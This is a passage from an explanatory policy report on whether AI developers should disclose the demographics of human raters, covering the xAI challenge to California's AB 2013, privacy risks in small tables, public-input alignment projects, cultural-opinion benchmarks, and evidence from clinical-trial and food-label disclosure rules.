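Bernal was inclined to see the required facts as uncontroversial, but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could use the summaries. But xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, because later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law requires more than necessary.

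xAI's vagueness claim also failed. The company had complained that it couldn't tell whether a "high-level summary" meant 100 words or 100 pages, and that the law doesn't define "dataset". Bernal replied that the law lists what the summary must include, and that xAI used "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. xAI did win on one point, its right to bring the case, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

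xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its opening brief, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports, argues that California had offered no interest beyond "consumer curiosity", which is not enough. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, took California's side. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains its view that courts should be more lenient towards laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products. On 18 November xAI again asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and the court had published no decision by 28 November. AB 2013 therefore remains in force, but no court has made a final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

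### Would a table of raters be "factual and uncontroversial"?

No court has ruled on a duty to publish rater demographics, so any answer has to extend these cases to a new situation. A table of countries, languages and label shares looks factual, because an auditor could check it against the vendor's records. Unlike the notice in *NIFLA*, the table describes how a company made its own product. The company wouldn't have to say whether the numbers were good or bad.

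Requiring companies to disclose raters' ethnicity, religion and politics is harder to defend against a free speech objection. The numbers may be accurate, but people disagree about the categories and about whether a rater's identity should matter at all. A company could argue that the table forces it to imply that its raters' backgrounds bias its model. Whether that makes the table controversial depends on whether a court considers the accuracy of the figures or their subject. Letting companies add an explanation and use local census categories would help, but might not be enough.

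A law would be most vulnerable if it asked for opinions. A company that had to explain whether its pool was "sufficiently diverse", or predict how its raters might bias the model, could rely on *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*. Instructions are an intermediate case. Publishing the text that raters received is a statement of fact, but if the state demanded only the passages on hate speech or immigration, it would come close to the reports in *X Corp.*

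The law's purpose also matters. Bernal rejected xAI's argument about bias partly because xAI relied on a phrase about data "riddled" with biases that came from a trade union federation, not from the statute or a legislator. If legislators announced that rater reports were meant to make chatbots represent more cultures, a developer could argue that the state was trying to change its models' output. In the United States, informing customers is a safer aim than cultural representation, even if the required table is the same.

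Under *Central Hudson*, the state would also have to show that the information is useful. The experimental evidence would help only a little, because Ali and colleagues found only small differences between models trained on different groups' ratings. California could argue that customers may care who shaped a product even if the effect is small, but a court might consider that interest mere curiosity.

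### Can raters refuse to answer?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from collecting or using data on someone's ethnicity, religion or political opinions unless an exception applies. Companies can use data on age, gender and country of residence more easily, but they still need a legal basis. The GDPR would cover a Berlin vendor that hires German raters, but generally not a US vendor that hires Kenyans, whose rights would depend on other laws.

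One exception is explicit consent, which is valid only if the person can refuse without being penalized. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because the employer has power over them. Many raters are freelancers, but they may depend just as much on a vendor that decides who gets the next job. A rater might worry that leaving the religion question blank will seem difficult. If the vendor is filling a quota of Muslim raters, anyone who refuses to answer loses that work.

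A European law could authorise collecting sensitive data for statistics or for an important public interest, but it would need safeguards. The permission that the EU added in July 2026 for correcting bias doesn't cover routine reports about a workforce. The simplest rule would require companies to report raters' country, language and age, and let each rater choose whether to answer questions about religion, ethnicity and politics.

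### What a small table can reveal

Removing names doesn't always make a table anonymous. The invented figures below describe 40 raters at an office in Denmark.

| Age | Christian | Muslim | No religion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| 35–54 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 55 and over | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 21 | 6 | 13 | 40 |

Only one rater aged 35 to 54 is Muslim. If the developer also releases individual judgments with each rater's age and religion, a colleague who knows her could find every judgment she made, including which answers about abortion or immigration she preferred. All six older raters are Christian, so anyone who knows that a 60-year-old neighbour is one of the raters learns his religion without working out which of the six he is.

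Statistical agencies often hide cells below a minimum size. With a minimum of five, the developer would hide the 1, but a reader could recover it by subtracting 7 and 6 from the row total of 14. To prevent this, the developer could hide the "Muslim" and "No religion" figures for both younger age groups. A reader could then work out only that between zero and six of the raters aged 35 to 54 are Muslim. Protecting one person this way removes four of the nine cells, which cover 19 of the 40 raters. It also doesn't protect the older Christians, because their cell is large enough to publish.

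Publishing less detailed figures can protect raters' privacy. If the developer publishes age and religion in separate tables, every figure is at least five and nobody can infer an older rater's religion, but readers can no longer see how age and religion are related. Combining Denmark with Norway and Sweden would also make the cells larger, but it would hide differences between the countries. Comparing successive reports can also reveal a rater's religion. If a rater leaves and the number of Muslim raters falls from 6 to 5, her colleagues can work out that she is Muslim. Rounding to the nearest five would prevent this, because both reports would show 5.

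Publishing label shares creates a further risk. A group of five raters meets the minimum, but if one of them supplied 90 per cent of the group's judgments, the published share mostly describes that person's work. Disclosure rules should therefore set a minimum number of raters and also limit how much of the group's total can come from any one of them.

Hiding small numbers affects minorities most, and these are often the groups readers want to know about. But an entry of "fewer than 5" still shows, for example, that a company had almost no Tamil-speaking raters. Readers mainly lose information about groups defined by several traits, such as older Tamil-speaking women. Developers with thousands of raters would have to hide less than a start-up with 30.

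In a voluntary anonymous survey, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, raters can skip questions and the company can't connect answers to names. It also can't connect them to judgments, so it can report how many raters belong to each group but not what share of the judgments each group made. To find those shares, it could ask raters roughly how many judgments they had made, or have an independent body match the answers to the work and return only totals. The independent body would hold identifiable data, so the GDPR would still apply. Neither method covers raters who don't respond, and a small survey needs the same protection as any other small table. Publishing percentages instead of counts isn't enough, since a reader can often convert them back into numbers of people.

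### Public or confidential reports

Disclosing some of this information only to a regulator or an auditor would weaken the trade-secret objection, because competitors wouldn't see it. In the Ninth Circuit, it would also weaken the speech objection. PPC Land notes that Bernal treated AB 2013 as direct disclosure to the public, which usually receives strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Factual reports to the government get more lenient treatment under *Stolfi*, but *NetChoice* shows that confidentiality isn't enough to make a demand for opinions constitutional.

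Confidential disclosure to a regulator doesn't always protect raters. A government that persecutes a religious minority could use a list of raters' beliefs against them. It would be safer for an independent auditor to inspect the records at the company or vendor, take no copies, and report only totals to the regulator.

The drawback is that customers and outside researchers would learn nothing directly. A user couldn't compare two companies' raters, and a regulator short of staff might never read the reports. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in the xAI case arguing that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its training data. The same argument supports publishing at least basic facts about raters. The table shows one way to divide the information.

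| Information | Main objection | Public report | Regulator or auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, languages and label shares | Small groups may identify people | Totals, with small numbers hidden | Full figures |
| Religion, ethnicity and politics | Privacy; possibly compelled speech | Broad totals from voluntary answers | Auditor checks the method, not named answers |
| Vendors | Rivals may hire the same experts | Number of vendors and their countries | Names and contracts |
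| Instructions | Rivals may copy them | The question raters answered and the main principles | Full text |
| Individual judgments | Privacy and trade secrecy | None | A random sample, without names |

Rater instructions are the hardest item to divide into public and confidential parts. They may be the most valuable part of the report to a competitor, but the public also needs them to interpret the raters' demographics. Developers could publish a summary with the model and the full text a year or two later, when it would be less useful to rivals. But by then many users would have moved on to a newer model trained under different instructions.

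## Could disclosure make models more culturally representative?

Suppose a company's first rater report shows that people in the United States supplied 80 per cent of the judgments behind a chatbot with users in 150 countries. Publishing that figure can change the advice the chatbot gives someone in Jakarta only through a series of further steps, each of which can fail.

| Step | What must be true | How it can fail |
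|---|---|---|
| The report shows a skewed pool | It gives label shares by country | It gives only headcounts, or groups countries into "Asia" and "other" |
| Someone compares the pool with a target | The company or the law names a population | The company picks a target that its pool already matches |
| Pressure follows | Customers, journalists or officials read the report and care | Nobody reads it, or critics demand opposite changes |
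| Recruitment changes | The company can find and afford suitable raters | It hires people much like those it already had, or uses a model instead |
| Judgments change | The new raters disagree with the old ones and can express it | Screening, instructions or near-identical answers leave little room for disagreement |
| The model changes | Training preserves the difference | Averaging favours the majority, or other training outweighs the ratings |

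If each step had an 80 per cent chance of success, and the steps were independent, the whole chain would work about 26 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but good evidence for one or two steps isn't enough to show that the whole chain works.

A law could secure the first two steps by specifying the fields and the target population, but it has less control over the pressure that follows. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that having to disclose demographic breakdowns can make companies confront biases they would otherwise overlook, but that information may not prevent harm if people lack the context to interpret it or a means of redress.

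The company could respond by hiring Indonesians who studied abroad and already do English-language work for the same vendor, which would improve the country figures at little cost. It could also have a model do more of the judging, leaving fewer human raters to report on.

### When do raters need to represent anyone?

Coyne considers complaints about a skewed rater pool misplaced if raters only extend the designers' judgment, because a company that wants its own decisions copied would naturally choose people who think like its staff. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT mostly had this role, and the company generally rejected applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75 per cent of the time.

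Recruiting in more countries may achieve little under such a rule. Suppose 60 per cent of Indonesian applicants favour deferential advice about family, while the other 40 per cent, like the company's staff, favour candid advice. If 40 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second pass the screening test, 57 per cent of the Indonesians hired will favour candour. The report would show more Indonesian raters, but most of them would hold a view that only a minority of the Indonesian applicants shared.

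When raters supply evidence, representation matters for questions about a community's views, but not for expert questions such as whether a medicine dose is correct. People exposed to a harm are often the ones who can foresee it, so Coyne argues that finding out how an answer might harm people calls for a diverse pool of raters more than a proportional one. A pool of 1,000 that matched the world's population would include one rater from a country of 8 million people, and a company looking for harms there would want many more.

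A representative pool is essential when raters have authority. Nobody elected them, so their only claim to decide for the public is that they are a random or representative sample of it. If a company publishes a well-balanced table of raters but keeps overruling them, readers may think the public made choices that the company made. Coyne warns that this can become "responsibility laundering", in which a developer appears to pass on blame for harmful answers while keeping control. A report on raters that omits their instructions and the rules for overruling them could make this easier.

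Coyne recommends choosing raters' role separately for each kind of judgment. Designers can reasonably settle a chatbot's tone themselves, while raters should provide evidence about what is offensive or factually correct. Coyne favours letting representatives of the public decide how a chatbot should handle political controversies, such as whether it should take a position or decline to answer. A law that required one balanced pool of raters for all of these tasks would therefore be too blunt. Requiring a breakdown of raters by task would make more sense, because readers could then check whether the raters on contested questions were representative.

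### Why a balanced pool can still serve the majority

Even perfect recruitment doesn't guarantee that a model will serve everyone in the population. Suppose that a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". In a perfectly representative pool, 70 per cent of raters prefer a secular answer and 30 per cent prefer one that draws on religious faith. The reward model will score the secular answer 0.85 higher. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, the ideal result of training it on these scores is

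odds of X over Y after training = odds before training × exp((r(X) − r(Y))/β)

If the chatbot initially gives both answers equally often and β is 1, it will end up giving the secular answer 70 per cent of the time, matching the population. If β is 0.1, that rises to more than 99.9 per cent. Real training shifts the answers in the same direction, though not to exactly these figures.

With the weaker penalty, the mix of raters matters little unless it changes which side has the majority. If the share of raters who prefer the religious answer rose from 10 per cent to 30 per cent, nearly every user would still get the secular answer. Even the chatbot that matches the population gives religious users an answer they don't want 70 per cent of the time, because it has no information about who is asking.

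Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the failure to account for minorities when doing so is ethically important. People often accept majority rule because they expect to win on other issues. But a religious minority that is outnumbered on one question about faith will probably be outnumbered on most of them. Some developers worsen the problem by discarding or down-weighting items on which raters disagree, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as a common practice. These items are likely to include many of the questions that divide cultures.

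Developers can counter this by giving extra weight to a minority's judgments, or by using a method that Coyne attributes to Ramesh and colleagues (2024), which prioritizes the groups that the model serves worst. Gordon and colleagues (2022) predict how each rater would judge an item and let the developer choose whose predicted judgments count, as if picking a jury. A developer could also train the chatbot to offer both answers or ask what the user wants. None of these methods requires a perfectly balanced pool, but each needs some raters from the minority.

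### When the answers are too alike

Raters can only choose from the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, by the team behind the Community Alignment dataset, most of them at Meta, investigated this problem. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, in a local language and chose from four answers to each. For most of the requests, the researchers had selected model-generated answers that reflected opposing values, either secular against traditional or self-expression against economic and physical security.

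People within each country varied widely in the answers they chose, but almost all the English answers from the 21 language models the researchers tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to the same request, often none was traditional, so a rater who wanted a traditional answer could not choose one.

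The researchers then tested how this affects training by having a model act as the rater and always choose the answer closest to a particular value, such as tradition. This is like hiring only raters who hold traditional values and apply them consistently. Yet with ordinary sets of answers, the trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. Using answers from 21 different models didn't solve the problem.

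The researchers got a wider range of values by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 per cent to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one that emphasised security rose from 30 per cent to 53 per cent. Models fine-tuned on choices between these answers beat the original models about 70 to 90 per cent of the time.

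This is strong evidence that changing the raters can fail if the developer doesn't also change the answers they judge. It doesn't show that people would prefer the resulting models, because the same model both chose the training answers and scored the results. A rater report should therefore describe how the developer generated the answers and how much they differed, because a company could otherwise spend heavily on new raters and get almost the same chatbot.

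### Instructions and principles that outweigh the raters

Strict instructions can also keep even a perfectly representative rater pool from changing the training data. If the guidelines tell raters to prefer candid advice whenever the user is an adult, Indonesian and American raters who follow them will make the same choices.

AI feedback also reduces the raters' influence. Suppose a model makes 80 per cent of all judgments and the company cuts the American share of the human judgments from 80 to 40 per cent. This moves only 8 per cent of all judgments to people in other countries. If support for an answer differs by 50 percentage points between those people and the Americans, overall support will shift by 4 points.

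When the judging model follows written principles, the people who wrote them may matter more than the raters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, quotes Anthropic describing the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 as an account of "Anthropic's intentions". A commentary from LawAI, a legal research group, points out that AI constitutions, unlike legal ones, don't come from a democratic process. Coyne adds that the judging model uses its pretraining data to interpret the principles. Its understanding of a word like "respectful" could therefore come mostly from English-language text.

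*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a clear set of written principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowd workers. A Nigerian reader who dislikes a principle can object to its wording, but she would find nothing specific to challenge in a table showing the number of Nigerian raters.

### Asking the public

Several projects have asked members of the public what principles or values a chatbot should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) went further and trained a model on the results. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region but not race, and screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates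 and unusable proposals, 275 remained.

To protect minorities, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. They sorted participants into two groups by voting pattern, then multiplied the proportions of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose group A contains two thirds of the participants, and 90 per cent of group A but only 40 per cent of group B support a rule. About 73 per cent of all participants support the rule, but its consensus score is only 0.36. The cut-off for inclusion was about 0.72, which two groups would reach if roughly 85 per cent of each agreed.

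*Alignment as Jurisprudence* still describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The measure protects only the groups it identifies, so a religious minority spread across both groups could be outvoted in each. It also leaves out the rules the groups disagree on most, so the constitution offers little guidance on the questions that divide them.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the one Anthropic had at the time. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model declined to answer. The public's model also relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, and did about as well in mathematics and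 language understanding.

However, its answers to opinion-poll questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions, in line with the public's request for impartiality.

Both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings, so a report on rater demographics would have been identical for the two, even though one used rules from 1,002 members of the public and the other used a company's rules. The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model, but it covered one country, and the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing such constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely these models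 follow a specific principle.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also consulted Americans, in a project that OpenAI funded. The institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes how 500 people considered divisive questions, such as how a chatbot should respond to a request for advice about abortion. The institute compiled what it calls their wisest moral intuitions into a "moral graph" that developers can use in training.

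OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey had roughly 1,000 participants in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English. About a third lived in the US, which leaves an average of about 37 for each of the other countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

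The 80 per cent figure may overstate agreement with the Model Spec, because the model that did the ranking had already learned from human preferences. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements between cultures for later research. Its staff reviewed the proposed changes but did not ask participants to check the final versions. The company measured agreement with its rules but did not measure whether the changes made a chatbot more representative.

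In January 2026 OpenAI released a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), built from the same participants' reasons for their rankings. It contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. The full version keeps conflicting views, while the core version usually keeps four compatible and highly rated criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that calls for relevant Islamic context and another that calls for leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks. The core version omits both but requires the answer to mention gender equality.

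Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants, but they released both versions, so readers can see what the summary left out. In a follow-up with 982 people, including 297 new participants from 31 countries, people preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. The criteria therefore reflect people's preferences to some extent, but they predict an individual's choice only modestly better than chance.

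| Project | Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 in the US | Proposed and voted on rules | A model with less stereotyping, but no closer to US political opinion |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | 500 in the US | Considered values behind divisive questions | A "moral graph" for use in training |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 3,603 in 5 countries | Chose between deliberately varied answers | A public dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English |
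| OpenAI | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranked answers and explained their choices | Changes to the Model Spec |
| Hitzig and colleagues | The same people, plus 297 new ones for testing | Wrote and rated criteria | A public dataset for scoring models |

Only Huang and colleagues trained a model on public input and compared it with an otherwise identical model, and all their participants were American. None of these projects shows that input from many countries made a chatbot more representative of those countries.

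### Testing the answers against surveys

Researchers can test a model's answers instead of asking who trained it. GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Researchers ask a model these questions and compare its answers with those of people surveyed in each country.

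Suppose 70 per cent of people in country A and 30 per cent in country B agree with a statement, and a model agrees with it in 95 out of 100 attempts. The total variation distance between the model's answers and the population's is 0.25 for country A and 0.65 for country B. The model's answers are much closer to country A's, but they rarely reflect the view of the 30 per cent of people there who disagree.

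Tests of this kind have repeatedly found that models lean towards Western views. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked 12 models ten survey questions on subjects such as religion, abortion and trust. They could place ten of the models on a map of 88 countries' values, and all ten, including four developed in China, were on the side that emphasises self-expression.

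The exact positions are much less reliable. Rewriting the introductory prompt in a friendly or combative tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as the distance between some countries. Nguyen and Ahmad compared this kind of noise with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompts) / variation between models

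In 49 of 117 cases, or 42 per cent, the ratio was above 1, which means that the noise was larger than the differences the test was supposed to detect. But the ratio would also be high if the test correctly located every model and they all gave nearly the same Western answer, because the differences between them would be tiny. The result is therefore a better reason to distrust rankings of models than to doubt that they cluster together. Most of the 12 models were small, and larger ones may be steadier, although GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of its ten questions.

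Larger models were unstable in an earlier study too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues also found that a model's match with a culture on some subjects didn't reliably predict its match on others, and that instructions to adopt a country's perspective had erratic effects.

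A test can also create the appearance of a national bias by forcing a choice. Another team had studied models' preferences by making them choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten lives in the US or ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues let a model answer that it was indifferent, they could not reproduce the main findings.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that asking questions in a country's language can significantly improve how well a model's answers match opinion there. A company could therefore report a better or worse score for the same model by choosing the language of the test. This variation isn't necessarily a flaw, since someone writing in Hindi may want different advice from someone writing in English. But a company that publishes a score needs to specify the language, the exact prompts and how much the results varied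 across languages and prompts.

### What can each method detect?

Tests of a model's outputs come closer than rater demographics to measuring what users receive, and outsiders can run them without the company's permission. They also pick up the effects of pretraining and written principles, which a table of rater demographics doesn't show. But they can't identify which part of training caused a result. A developer could also train a model on the survey questions used in a test, which would improve its score without changing the advice it gives about, for example, a family quarrel.

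Rater reports can show that nobody in a country judged any answers, or that everyone there had to work in English. They also help readers judge whether a company's claim to have consulted the public is fair. A model could match Indonesian opinion because its developer trained it on survey data, even if no Indonesian had a say in how it behaves. People who care only about the quality of the answers might not mind, but those who think the public should have authority over a chatbot would object.

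The two kinds of evidence are most useful together, because each combination of results suggests a different explanation:

| | The model's answers match local opinion | The model's answers don't match local opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced pool | The raters may have had the intended effect, but so may other training | Check the instructions, the variety of answers, the averaging and the share of AI feedback |
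| Narrow pool | Pretraining or written principles may have supplied the missing views, or the test may be too crude | The raters are one possible cause, along with pretraining and the principles |

A developer could also ask people in each country to compare the finished chatbot's answers with good alternatives, in their own languages, and publish the results. If 85 per cent of people in country A preferred the chatbot's answers but only 35 per cent in country B did, the chatbot would be serving country A better, however balanced its rater pool was. The developer would need to recruit new participants to avoid testing the chatbot on the tastes of the people who trained it. OpenAI did this with its second group of InstructGPT contractors, but it used the same vendors as for the first group, and the developer would need to recruit from the whole population.

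## Do disclosure rules change what companies do, and can they be checked?

None of the main AI laws requires developers to report rater demographics, so nobody has measured how such a rule would affect recruitment. The closest comparison is medical research in the United States, where government agencies have for decades asked researchers who takes part in clinical trials. Researchers now report participants' race and ethnicity much more often than before, but the mix of participants has changed much less.

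### Thirty years of counting trial participants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, can refuse to fund a study. The NIH Revitalization Act of 1993 requires the research it supports to include women and minorities, and by 1995 the agency was rejecting proposals that had no strategy for recruiting a diverse group. *Inclusion of people of color in psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, a review that treats the Act as a benchmark, reports that minorities made up 36.7 per cent of participants in NIH research in 1995 and 37.2 per cent in 2016. The number of minority participants rose from about 1 million to almost 15 million, but total enrolment grew about as fast. The figures start two years after the Act, so they would miss any earlier improvement.

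*Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity* found a more favourable result in 363 NIH-funded trials with children. Reporting was high, and minority groups made up a larger share of participants than of the US population. But the study didn't compare these trials with earlier ones, so it can't show how much the NIH's policies changed enrolment.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied more on publicity. In 2014 it started publishing the demographic make-up of the trials behind newly approved drugs, in a programme called Drug Trials Snapshots. Zaaijer and Groen (2025), in *Longitudinal clinical trial enrollment trends across 341 US FDA-approved drugs*, examined drugs approved between 2017 and 2023. At least 95 per cent of the trials gave figures for White, Black and Asian participants, and 90 per cent did so for Hispanic participants. But only 6 per cent had adequate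 numbers from all four groups, meaning that no group's share was significantly below its share of the US population. The proportion of trials with enough Asian participants rose over the period, while the proportion with enough Hispanic participants fell. The proportion with enough Black participants also fell after 2019.

The table shows how some enrolment figures changed over time.

| What researchers measured | Earlier | Later |
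|---|---|---|
| Minority share of participants in NIH research | 36.7% (1995) | 37.2% (2016) |
| Women's share in studies behind FDA approvals | 37% (2014) | 57% (2019) |
| Black share in dementia trials | 6.2% (2000–2015) | 6.1% (2016–2019) |
| Asian share in dementia trials | 4.9% (2000–2015) | 1.2% (2016–2019) |
| Hispanic share in dementia trials | 2.2% (2000–2015) | 0.7% (2016–2019) |

The rise in women's share that *Advocating for collaboration among key partners to promote diversity in clinical studies* reports may reflect an unusually low starting figure in 2014 rather than the success of Snapshots. *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials* found equal numbers of men and women in trials for drugs approved between 2011 and 2013, before the programme existed. Women's share was about 50 per cent in 2022 and 2023, and in cancer trials it stayed at 40 per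 cent.

The dementia figures come from *Racial and Ethnic Representation in Dementia Clinical Trials Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, which covers the US, the UK and Canada. All 34 later trials reported data on ethnicity, whereas 67 of the earlier ones did not. Part of the fall in the Asian and Hispanic shares may be due to changes in the data, because the share of participants listed as "unknown or other" rose from 3 to 10 per cent and the earlier figures come only from trials that chose to report. Still, representation did not visibly improve when every trial reported ethnicity.

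Breast cancer research shows much the same pattern. *Examining the Representation of Minority Race and Ethnicity Groups in Breast Cancer* covered 1,068 US trials published between 2012 and 2022. By 2022, 92 per cent reported race or ethnicity, but over the whole period only 6 per cent had more than 80 per cent of the expected share of participants from each of the Asian, Black and Hispanic groups.

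Regulators get more complete data when they collect and publish the figures themselves. *Demographic recruitment bias of adults in United States randomized clinical trials* found that many trials between 2008 and 2019 omitted race and ethnicity despite FDA recommendations. Zaaijer and Groen contrast the high reporting rates for approved drugs with 43 per cent for ongoing trials.

Where a trial was held seems to have mattered more than the duty to report on it. In Zaaijer and Groen's data, Black participants made up 17.7 per cent of the average trial held entirely in the US, above their 13.7 per cent share of the population, while Asian participants made up only 2.3 per cent. The median trial drew 47 per cent of its participants from the US for drugs approved in 2020, but 25 per cent for drugs approved in 2023. China, meanwhile, doubled its share of the world's trials. Zaaijer and Groen think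 this shift probably explains the fall in Black representation. Companies prefer countries whose regulators enforce a common set of standards, because a single global trial can then support applications in several markets. They hold less than 3 per cent of trials in other countries.

AI developers may face similar incentives. A vendor that already has an office, a payment system and English-speaking managers in Manila is easier to use than one that would have to set these up in Kinshasa. A table published after training discloses that choice too late to change it. A law could instead make developers file a target and a recruitment plan before they hire anyone. Drug companies voluntarily sent the FDA 91 such plans in 2020 and 2021, although 1,159 late-stage trials began in 2020 alone. A voluntary scheme for AI might therefore reach few developers.

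None of these studies compares trials covered by a reporting rule with similar trials that were not, so enrolment might have become less balanced without the rules. But the figures give little reason to expect that reporting alone would broaden a rater pool.

### Food labels and three gaps in disclosure rules

Supporters of AI disclosure often take food labels as their model, but Shen and colleagues use the history of those labels as a warning. They describe three gaps: the disclosures a rule requires may not serve its goals (the specification gap), may not all be checked (the enforcement gap), and may not change behaviour (the impact gap).

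AB 2013, California's law on training data, shows how a specification gap can arise. One legislative committee wanted Californians to make informed purchases. Another hoped to reduce bias and false answers and ease privacy and copyright problems. A trade union federation wanted workers to know what data had gone into AI tools that might assess them. The high-level summary that the law requires can't serve all these goals. Shen and colleagues recommend choosing a clear goal and requiring disclosure of the facts that serve it.

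If a disclosure rule about raters had a goal such as "more diversity", companies would probably respond with a vague paragraph. To let Brazilians know whether other Brazilians had judged a chatbot's advice on family and religion, legislators would have to require companies to report what share of the labels on those subjects came from Brazil. A rule meant to protect raters would need to require figures on pay and working conditions, and could leave out religion.

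Disclosure rules are poorly enforced even for food, where officials can test the product. The FDA proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973. When it tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless gave up random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Enforcement appears stricter in Mexico, so weak checking isn't inevitable.

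Competitors sometimes check each other's claims. The juice maker POM Wonderful, for example, sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice. An AI company would find it harder to challenge a rival's table of rater demographics, because it can't get the records behind the table the way a juice maker can buy and test a rival's juice.

AB 2013 gives officials few ways to enforce it. It names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format for disclosures. Under California's general unfair competition law, the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, or $25,000 for a company with one violation for each of ten models. Private plaintiffs can sue only if the missing disclosure cost them money, and they can't collect penalties. Someone who received unsuitable advice about a family quarrel would struggle to show such a loss.

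Disclosure can also be riskier for a company than withholding information. Shen and colleagues note that a company may invite a copyright or privacy lawsuit by describing its data fully, so it may prefer the small risk of a penalty for not doing so. A developer might similarly fear a discrimination claim if it published how many raters from each country failed its screening test.

By January 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all formally complied with AB 2013 by posting documents. Anthropic's describes how the company acquired and processed its data, and Google's acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. OpenAI's repeats almost word for word the stock sentence from its system cards about data from users and from "human trainers and researchers", so the company's disclosure about raters under the law is one it was already making voluntarily.

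### When does information change behaviour?

For disclosure to work, the information has to be accurate, people have to act differently because of it, and companies have to respond in a way that serves the policy's purpose. Shen and colleagues draw on a study of 18 disclosure policies by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, which found that many were ineffective or even counterproductive because the information was poor or companies found loopholes.

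A table of rater demographics would have trouble influencing companies through individual users. A student in Lagos who asks a chatbot for advice is unlikely to look up what share of the labels came from raters in Nigeria, and if she switches to another chatbot, the first company won't know why she left. A Nigerian bank choosing a chatbot for its customers has more reason to read the table and can tell the developer what it wants.

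Shen and colleagues also cite Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people find the large amount of mandatory information neither comprehensible nor useful. US borrowers taking out a federal home loan face 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm them and don't stop predatory lending. Shen and colleagues therefore want AI rules to provide detailed disclosures to journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn them into advice that ordinary people can use. For example, a newspaper could rank chatbots by the share of their raters who worked in Portuguese.

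For disclosure to change what companies do, customers also need an alternative to switch to. If all the leading developers hire raters through the same few vendors, their demographic tables may look alike, and a customer who dislikes one developer's rater pool will find no better one.

Companies can also respond to a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. When US law made food companies list sesame as an allergen, sesame began to appear on more ingredient lists, because companies risked less by over-reporting it than by missing it. Shoppers with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from.

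### Why a model can't identify its raters

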